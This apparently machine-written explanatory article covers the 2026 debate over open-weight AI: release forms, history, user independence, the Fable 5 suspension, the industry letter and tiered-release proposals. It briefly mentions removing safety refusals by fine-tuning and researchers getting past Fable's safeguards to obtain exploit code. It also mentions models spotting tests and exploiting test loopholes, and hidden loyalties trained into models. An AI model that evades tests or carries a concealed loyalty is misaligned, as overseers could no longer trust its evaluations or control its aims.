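# Open-weight AI, independence from large AI firms, and whether defenders can keep open release safe

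## What open weights are and what is in dispute

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and alter. Better-known AI products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models, which stay on machines their makers control. Users reach closed models only over the internet, so the makers can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. In 2026 the most capable models are closed, and the best open-weight ones trail them by some months. AI companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether anyone should keep publishing weights once models can give real help with serious crimes.

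### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation. A program turns text into numbers and combines them, layer after layer, with a fixed set of other numbers to produce a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and starts again. The fixed numbers are the weights, and they account for almost all the differences between models. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced a model with 65 billion weights.

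The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A computer gives the model a passage with the next fragment hidden, compares the model's guess with the real text, and works out which way to move each weight to make the right answer more probable. It then moves every weight a little: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $L$ measures how wrong the guess was and $\eta$ is a small step size. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

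Running a finished model uses the same calculation as training, but without correcting the weights. It requires the file of weights and a computer with enough memory to hold them. At two bytes each, 65 billion weights take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training from where its maker stopped, with far fewer examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) recounts how Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Makers use further training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can use the same method to remove those refusals.

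### From closed service to open source

There are several arrangements between keeping a model secret and making it fully public, and Bengio and colleagues list seven. The table below merges the two most open of them and adds the one Meta (2023) chose for the first LLaMA. Researchers could apply for that model's weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that barred commercial use. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the maker's machines.

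| Form of release | Run | Inspect | Alter | Keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No | No | No | No | Flamingo (Google) |
| Application only | In the maker's application | No | No | No | Midjourney v7 |
| API | On the maker's machines | No | No | No | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | On the maker's machines | No | Through the maker's service | No | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
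| Weights for approved applicants | On one's own machines | Weights | Within the licence | Yes, in practice | LLaMA (Meta, 2023) |
| Open weights | On one's own machines | Weights | Yes | Yes | Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, training data and code | On one's own machines | All three | Yes, including the training itself | Yes | BLOOM (BigScience) |

People often use "open source" loosely for everything in the last two rows. Open-source software normally comes with a licence that places very few conditions on its users, and an open-source model would also come with its training data and training code. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences and no training code, so Bengio and colleagues class them as open-weight only. According to the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, the practical difference is that open weights let people run a model, while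 open source lets them build a similar one. Few people have the money to rebuild a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, so the argument over safety is mostly about weights.

The one sharp break in the table is where the weights leave the maker's machines. Conditions attached after that point have little effect. Within a week of LLaMA's restricted release, someone leaked the weights to the public through the message board 4chan, according to iiab.live's *LLaMA*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

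### No off switch and no recall

Two facts about released weights drive the whole dispute, and the two sides agree on both.

The maker of a released model cannot switch it off. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the maker, so the maker has no account to suspend or service to shut down.

The developer also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. GitHub and Hugging Face, the websites where most people download code and models, can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse. But deletion does not stop a determined person who has kept a copy or can find one elsewhere. Similarly, a developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

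*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July open letter from companies in favour of open release, acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control but disputes how bad that is. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters regard the lack of an off switch as the strength of open models, since no single company can decide who uses them or how. Anyone who relies on a downloaded model, whether a hospital or a criminal, can keep using it even if the supplier changes its terms or goes bankrupt.

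### A short history

The argument over open release is older than today's open-weight models. OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that wanted to make its papers and code public and share any patents. The wording on its website today is that it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015), but the original ended "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release with those words on the day, and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted them from OpenAI's site. The founders therefore did qualify their aim on safety grounds, though the page no longer includes that qualification.

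Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined two developers, Dr. Good, who tests a powerful AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests and is therefore faster. If Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person determines how soon a powerful AI is running. Alexander granted that openness would prevent a monopoly of power if progress were slow and AI easy to control, but he feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to superhuman ability too quick for anyone to correct mistakes. The post also quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, then co-chair of OpenAI, gave an early version of the defenders' case. He argued that most people are good and that their many AIs would contain those of the occasional bad actor.

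Alexander has since revised part of this. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he explained that he had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak and turn every recipient into a frontier laboratory. Training turned out to need vast computing power, so he says people who download weights today can use the model but cannot advance the frontier with it.

OpenAI soon moved away from openness. Willison (2024) quotes a message in which Ilya Sutskever, its first research director, uses the hard-takeoff argument to conclude that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI. An early OpenAI mission page likewise promised to spread the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was an early academic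 treatment of the question and found the short-term effects of openness mostly good and the later ones hard to predict. OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and did not release the weights of another large language model until 2025.

After LLaMA leaked, Meta deliberately published the weights of later versions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the policy in a letter excerpted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, arguing in part that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta has not followed the policy consistently. Its flagship of April 2026, Muse Spark, was closed, but in August the company released the smaller Muse Glimmer with open weights and promised to release Spark's weights too, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*.

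By then Chinese laboratories led the field in open models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, and by that August a model from Alibaba's Qwen family was the highest-ranked open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used leaderboard. The same month OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It reported that it had fine-tuned them for harmful tasks itself and that the fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

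According to a November 2026 congressional report that Uren summarises, 60 percent of American token requests through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that directs requests to different models, and tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The figure is at best a rough guide to how far Chinese models have spread, because it leaves out everyone who runs a model privately and customers who buy directly from a closed provider.

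The public dispute of 2026 started with another Chinese release, Moonshot's Kimi K3. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price, and the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories over "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another company's model (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials in Washington about powerful open models. Critics, including administration adviser David Sacks, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms.

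The open letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories. By the time Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*, OpenAI had joined and the total had reached 235. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban and wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

In the autumn, Anthropic published a warning about the Chinese model GLM-5.3 (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive, said that open weights carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, replied in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that both open and closed models have weaknesses, and that people can repair the ones they can see. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers et al., 2026), published in November,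 examines what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

Almost no one prominent has called for a full ban on open weights. Alexander said in August that nobody admitted to leading the other side. Named backers have proposed narrower measures: action against Chinese laboratories, compulsory testing, and staged release, in which a model starts closed and is opened up as evidence of its safety grows.

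### Two forms of defenders' victory

Supporters of open weights expect defenders to cope. That prediction needs a definition before anyone can test it, and there are two reasonable ones.

Defenders win in the weak sense if capable open-weight models stay available and no disaster provokes a ban. This is close to Alexander's formulation. He would be shocked if defenders managed it, but thinks they should have the chance to try.

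In its strong form, the claim that defenders can keep open release safe means that total harm is no greater than it would be if makers kept open-weight models closed. That is, $H_{\text{open}} \le H_{\text{closed}}$, where $H_{\text{open}}$ is the harm in a world with open release and $H_{\text{closed}}$ is the harm in an otherwise similar world without it. Both include damage done with closed models, which criminals also misuse, and $H_{\text{open}}$ falls whenever an open model helps a defender. For example, Hugging Face used an open model in July 2026 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because its questions set off the closed models' filters.

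Despite the names, neither form guarantees the other. Suppose open models make a hundred thousand small frauds slightly easier, and nobody traces the losses back to the models. No ban follows, so the weak form holds while the strong one fails. Or suppose a government outlaws open weights after a single frightening attack, even though defenders used them that year to prevent far more damage than the attack did. In that case the strong form held until the ban, but the weak one failed.

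They also call for different evidence. Anyone can see whether a ban has followed a disaster. The strong form requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, usually through marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions can accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raised expected harm by 5 percent over the one before (an invented figure), each increase would look tolerable, but the total increase would be 63 percent, since $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$. A fair test of the strong form therefore has to compare the present with a world in which capable models stayed closed throughout, because a comparison with the month before the latest release would hide most of the effect.

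### The positions and where they part

Four positions recur in the debate. Supporters of open release want people to own the AI they depend on, and see open weights as the way to achieve this. Critics want makers to withhold the weights of any model with dangerous capabilities. Alexander would leave open models alone for now and expects governments to act after the first serious harm. Others look for ways to protect people from dependence on a few firms without publishing weights, which critics of open release can also support.

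Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Does downloading a model make its user independent of the large AI firms?
2. How long a head start do defenders get, that is, how much time with a new capability before most attackers have it too?
3. Have attackers or defenders gained more in computer security since capable open models arrived?
4. How much would open models help someone who wanted to make a biological weapon, and can any safeguard survive the download?
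5. If an open model acted against human intentions, could people, with the help of other AI systems, hold it in check?

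## The case that open weights keep people independent of large AI firms

Supporters of open weights usually start from ownership. They argue that people will become unable to do without AI, at work and as citizens. They add that whoever controls access to it can set terms, watch users, refuse requests and withdraw the service, and that only a copy in the user's own hands removes that power. If all three claims are true, closed models give a few companies power over nearly everyone else, even if those companies behave well.

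The argument relies on a forecast that AI will become necessary. Most people today could give it up and keep their jobs, but the trend supports the forecast. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #175*, quotes results from the Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real remote-work projects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, completed 16.1 percent of them to a professional standard, against 4.2 percent for the company's earlier Opus 4.6. A freelancer can still compete with people who hand a sixth of their projects to AI, but probably couldn't if the share were two thirds. The same applies in civic life, where someone who contests a fine without AI is at a disadvantage if the office that issued it uses AI to draft its replies.

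Hardly anyone disputes that providers have these powers over their users, since the safety case for closed models depends on them. But the powers mostly affect law-abiding people, as Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the browser maker Mozilla, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He points out that a company can revoke access only for its own customers. He also argues that the attackers people worry about were never customers, which goes too far, because criminals use closed models as well.

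The third premise is the weakest, because competition, contracts and laws can also restrain a supplier. The best defence of it is that these restraints limit how a company uses its power but don't remove the power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. A supplier has no such power over a model on the user's own disk.

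### Yeomen and serfs

Alexander made the same point on Astral Codex Ten, writing that if AI becomes central to the future, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He did not explain the comparison, but its history helps clarify the argument.

A serf in medieval England farmed land that belonged to a lord and paid for it partly by working in the lord's own fields. He could not leave the manor without permission, and if the lord took the land back, the royal courts would not hear his complaint. A lenient lord might ask very little of him, but the serf could not make him stay lenient.

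The typical yeoman owned his farm. The courts protected his title, he owed nobody labour, and he could keep or sell what he grew. Ownership also mattered politically, because from 1430 a man needed freehold land worth forty shillings a year to vote in county elections. Voting was public, so a neighbour who could evict a voter could punish him for his vote. Thomas Jefferson later based a theory of the republic on this kind of independence, arguing in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) that people who depend on others for a living become subservient.

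The yeoman still depended on others. He bought iron, paid taxes and sold grain at prices he did not set. But he was independent in the sense that no single person could take away his living at will. That fairly modest standard is the right one to apply to AI. Users can meet it without making their own chips or training their own models, as long as no supplier can take away the model they work with.

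The comparison fails in one important respect, because land produces a new crop every year, whereas a downloaded model stays the same while newer ones overtake it, and its owner cannot produce the next one. Alexander also calls himself neutral on open weights, doubts that they will last, and says there are other ways to become a yeoman, though "fewer and harder" ones.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

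In June 2026, everyone who used Anthropic's newest model lost access to it in one evening. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive computer security.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter, Lutnick told the company to stop exporting both models to any destination and to stop giving access to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too.

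The reason Lutnick gave in the letter was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason, that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government had provided only verbal evidence of this. The source turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

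Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight line. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order took a product away from Anthropic's customers and left the capability freely available, including in a model that no American official could withdraw.

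The legal basis was thin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules on foreign nationals inside the United States cover the release of technology, but a customer who types in a prompt receives an answer, not the weights. Handing over the weights probably would count as a release. However, the export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation, so publishing weights might put them beyond the government's legal reach as well as its practical reach.

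Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the department's order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Thezvi worried most about the precedent that officials could have a model taken down on 90 minutes' notice.

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The controls on both models ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

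Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. But Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which counts against that reading. Whatever the government's motive, customers lost a tool over a dispute in which they had no part.

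Fable sessions already in progress ended in an error, and software that sent requests to the model stopped working, according to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, noted that customers in Britain had also lost access and raised the question of technological sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on.

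Fable came back on different terms. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it admitted would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July and had to buy credits after that. Since the launch, Anthropic had also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Although there were reasons for all of this, users of a single product had been subject to every power in the second premise within a month.

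The episode strengthens the case for open weights in a way its supporters had not emphasised. They mostly warn about what AI companies might choose to do, but here the company wanted to serve its customers and a government stopped it. The government could reach all of those customers by writing to the company alone. Someone with a downloaded model does not depend on the supplier's goodwill or its ability to resist pressure.

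But the harm was limited. Anthropic's other models kept running, so most people fell back on Opus 4.8 and lost only Fable's extra abilities for less than three weeks. Open models would not have given them those abilities in June either, since Kimi K3 came out only in July. The main advantage of a downloaded model would have been certainty, because the government could have extended the order to Opus 4.8 the next day but could not have cut off a model already saved on someone's disk.

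### Six different benefits

"Independence" covers several benefits, and they do not all come from the same feature of open weights.

| Benefit | How open weights provide it | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | A saved copy keeps running | Whoever holds the copy |
| Privacy | Requests never leave the user's machine | Whoever runs the model on their own hardware |
| Freedom to alter | The user can fine-tune the model and remove refusals | Whoever has the copy and the skill |
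| Price competition | Any company can sell access to the same model | All customers, including those of closed models |
| Outside scrutiny | Researchers can test the model and take it apart | Everyone who relies on it |
| No single point of failure | Many separate operators run the model | Everyone who relies on it |

People who never download an open model still gain from lower prices and other people's research. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" across the industry (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones.

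Privacy is much harder to get, because users need their own computer that can run the model. If they rent one, its owner could read their requests. A small business that uses an open model through a hosting company can choose among hosts and probably gets a better price, but it still has to trust the host with its data.

The freedom to alter a model is the hardest benefit of open weights to separate from the risk of misuse, because security researchers and criminals use the same methods to stop a model from refusing requests.

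Open weights remove some single points of failure but not others. When many operators run a model, one company's bankruptcy or one government's demand no longer cuts off everyone. But if most hospitals ran the same open model, they would all share any flaw in its weights. Using several different models protects against that kind of failure, so open weights help with it only if people use more than one.

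Krikorian supports open weights but thinks the argument about models risks overlooking that control now lies in the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. He compares users of a harness to farmers who bought their tractors outright and found that the manufacturer still controlled the software, which made them "owners on paper but renters in practice". He advises developers to store the memory their AI builds up in a format they can take elsewhere, and to keep a second model ready for use. He considers open weights necessary for independence but not sufficient.

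### The letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of the case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, publicised it on 24 July in his first post on X, and Willison credits Microsoft with organising it. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla all signed at the start. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline. Amazon and SpaceX are on the later list, and Microsoft stopped adding names after more than 270.

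A report that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open models prompted the letter, though Fortune (2026) noted that the letter does not mention China. It opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories propose that AI should develop in the same way. They then make three economic claims. The first is that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task. The second is that open weights create competition among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications as well as among model makers. The third is that open weights give customers control, so they don't get locked into one provider or lose the knowledge and capabilities they have built up with its model.

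The signatories also say that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the US government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

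The independence described in the letter belongs mostly to organisations. A hospital that runs its own model is independent of OpenAI, much as a yeoman was independent of the neighbouring lord. Its nurses do not gain the same independence, because the hospital can now set the terms, read the logs and withdraw access. The signatories do not discuss this, although Alexander's contrast was about individual people.

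They also have money at stake. Forlini says she is "not buying" the talk of democracy and national leadership. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and it has more reason to want those customers now that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips. Replit builds its products on models it does not make, so cheaper models lower its costs. OpenAI's motive is less obvious, since it signed within days of warning Washington about open models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had just been through close consultation with officials over GPT-5.6 Sol, feared a government that decides which models companies may sell.

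These interests explain who signed but do not make the claims false, and makers of closed models have an equally plain interest in tighter rules for open ones. The most useful evidence comes from Anthropic, the most prominent company that refused to sign, because it conceded part of the argument against its own interest. In his reply for the company, Amodei accepted the economic claims but rejected those about safety. He agreed that open weights expand access and give customers greater control, and that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

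### Concentrated power

A further argument is political and would apply even if closed AI were cheap, private and reliable. In a mild version, the Cato Institute argues that open models help prevent a top-down system in which a government could interfere with people's access to information. Supporters of open weights can also draw on two works from 2025 that describe worse possibilities.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, that check disappears. The paper describes three routes to a coup. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army and government later adopt. Or a small group could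 keep for itself the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Open weights mainly address the last of these, exclusive access, because anyone can download the capability. Even so, the release lag is some months, and a coup might take no longer than that. Open weights do little against a loyal robot army, because citizens running copies on laptops would still face a dictator whose copies control weapons. Publishing the weights also does not reliably expose a hidden loyalty, because researchers cannot yet read a model's aims directly from them.

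Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to share access to the strongest systems. They do not make open weights their remedy, and a legislature or a court could have access to those systems through a closed service.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is about a slower loss of power. It draws on the "resource curse", in which a government that lives on oil revenue does not need productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Drago and Laine fear that AI could put every government and large company in that position. Once machines do most of the work, ordinary people would lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.

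This is close to Alexander's worry about serfs, and owning a model would only partly address it. If everyone can download the same model, competition will push the price of anything it can do unaided down towards the cost of running it, so owning a copy will not provide much of a living. People would need to combine it with something others lack, such as local knowledge, customers' trust or land.

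Drago and Laine propose building technical defences against AI disasters, spreading AI that strengthens people instead of replacing them, and making institutions more democratic. Open weights fit the aim of spreading AI, and Drago and Laine favour decentralisation more than Davidson and his co-authors do. But they want the defences in order to make decentralisation safe, so their work is at most a conditional case for open release.

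## The case against releasing the weights of dangerous models

Most critics of open release accept that open weights make people more independent. But they object that publishing the weights also gives the model to everyone who would misuse it, and that the maker cannot undo the release if the model proves more dangerous than expected.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up ways of responding to misuse. In the autumn of 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because Claude runs on machines that Anthropic controls.

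The maker of an open-weight model would probably never have learned of the misuse, and could not have withdrawn the model or corrected every copy. Users can also remove a model's safeguards and share the result. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of these altered copies.

### Why irreversibility matters more for capable models

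Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, so waiting keeps both options available.

A simple model shows how much that choice is worth. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model has a dangerous capability that its developer's tests missed. If the model is closed, the developer can step in once the misuse comes to light, and the total harm is $h$. If it is open, the misuse continues until defenders find an answer, and the total harm is a larger amount, $H$. Open release is then worthwhile only if its extra benefits, $b$, exceed the expected cost of losing control:

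$$b > p\,(H - h)$$

With invented figures of 2 percent for $p$, 10 million dollars for $h$ and 5 billion dollars for $H$, the right-hand side is about 100 million dollars. A model that would almost certainly do no harm would therefore still need substantial benefits to justify its release.

For a weak model, the right-hand side is close to zero. A model that writes poor code remains poor at hacking, whatever its users do to it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. None of the critics discussed here wants to restrict such models.

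As models improve, $H$ rises, and $p$ may rise too. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests more often, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. Testing an open model is even harder because the developer has to consider every version users might make from it.

But the benefits also grow with capability, so the critics' argument depends on harm growing faster. They have no general proof that it does. Biology is their best candidate for a field where it does, because Amodei expects attackers there to need far less time than defenders.

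### What the critics would permit

Open weights have fewer critics than their supporters sometimes suppose. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, and that he knew of none that made open weights central to its campaigning. The critics disagree among themselves about what to allow.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest position. In July 2026 he titled a section of *AI #176 Part 2* "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". The corresponding heading in *AI #179 Part 2* covers only frontier models. On that wording, weaker models could still be released, but no test or safeguard would make a frontier model fit for release. He argues that no law can both promise never to restrict open models and prevent catastrophes. Even so, he supported a bill that requires providers to be able to shut down their models but exempts open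 weights. His claim that nothing can fix the problem is a prediction about research, and it would be wrong if someone built a safeguard that still worked after a model was downloaded.

Amodei denies wanting a ban, and in his July statement for Anthropic he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." Open weights matter to only one of the two fears he described.

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. This worries him whether or not the weights are public, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. To prevent this, he wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation.

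His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier in these respects. But he sees no point in banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since the people he worries about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He instead wants mandatory tests before release, with a complete exemption for less capable models.

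Anthropic would therefore let anyone publish a weak model without testing, and a capable one after testing. Amodei does not specify how capable a model must be to require testing, or what should happen to an open model that fails. A compulsory test achieves little unless failure blocks release, so his policy would probably forbid some open models. Alexander called the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If regulators failed models for having those abilities, the policy could keep the best open models off the market without banning any category of model.

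Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and all three of Amodei's measures would burden its competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks has again accused Amodei of regulatory capture. Some evidence counts against that charge. Anthropic's own models would face the same tests, most startups and universities would be exempt, and Amodei opposed the ban on Chinese models that would have protected his company most directly. But the exemption would not help a cheap model close to the frontier, such as Kimi K3, the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

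### Release in tiers

The best reason not to dismiss the objection as self-interest is that Z.AI accepts much of it, even though the company publishes the weights of its GLM models. In November 2026, Z.AI staff and researchers at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a framework (Tse et al.) that sorts models into three zones.

A model belongs in the green zone if its risk would be broadly acceptable even if someone altered it for malicious purposes. Its developer may publish the weights without restriction, along with documentation. In the yellow zone, the developer may release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, limit downloads to approved users, or offer it as a hosted service while deciding whether to release the weights. A model is in the red zone if it crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of ability in cyberattacks or biological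 weapons. The developer then suspends release until it has evaluated the model again.

Tse and colleagues set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open models than in closed ones, so a capability that is acceptable in a hosted service may be too dangerous in a downloadable model. The threshold also depends on how much harm society can absorb, so better computer security or stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders could make it safe to publish a model that would have been too dangerous a year earlier. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, whereas Amodei also wants alignment tests.

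The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, about which Anthropic later published a warning. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The stages gave testers and defenders time, but publishing the weights was as irreversible as it is in any other release. The framework is also voluntary, and each developer decides for itself which zone its model is in.

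In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object to this dependence on each developer's judgement. They point out that Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 as a possible aid to makers of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company's caution achieves little if another can release a similar model without a comparable check, though it does not prove R1 was unsafe, because general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk.

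They want common standards under which most models would stay open. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they would let verified researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank admit only approved users. Other researchers could work with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that does not expose the weights. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

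Verified downloads can leak, as Meta's first LLaMA did. One leaked copy gives away the whole model, whereas a leak from a medical database may expose only some of the records. Sandboxes avoid this problem because the maker keeps the weights, but users then get none of the independence that a downloaded copy provides.

### The marginal-risk reply

Supporters of open release respond that only marginal risk should count, meaning the risk a release adds to existing dangers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) agree that developers cannot recall or monitor open models, but they want evidence of how large that added risk is.

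They propose a method for measuring this. Stanford HAI, the institute where several of them work, says they adapted it from how computer security specialists analyse threats. The steps below follow the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), with an example added.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who would do what. Suppose criminals use an open model to search companies' software for flaws and break in.
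2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Criminals already have automated tools for finding flaws, and some of them hire experts. The break-ins they would manage anyway do not count against the model.
3. **Examine the existing defences.** Software companies run similar tools, pay outsiders to report flaws and issue patches.
4. **Find evidence of the added risk.** The analyst compares attackers who have the model with attackers who have only the older tools or closed models. If both groups find the same flaws, the release has added little.
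5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the addition.** Defenders might run the same model on their own software first. That helps less if customers take months to install the patches.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** One assumption might be that the next version will not be much better at finding flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams. Most of the studies had not clearly assessed how much risk open models add. They concluded that part of the dispute over open models arose because researchers had completed different steps of the framework and then disagreed about the overall risk.

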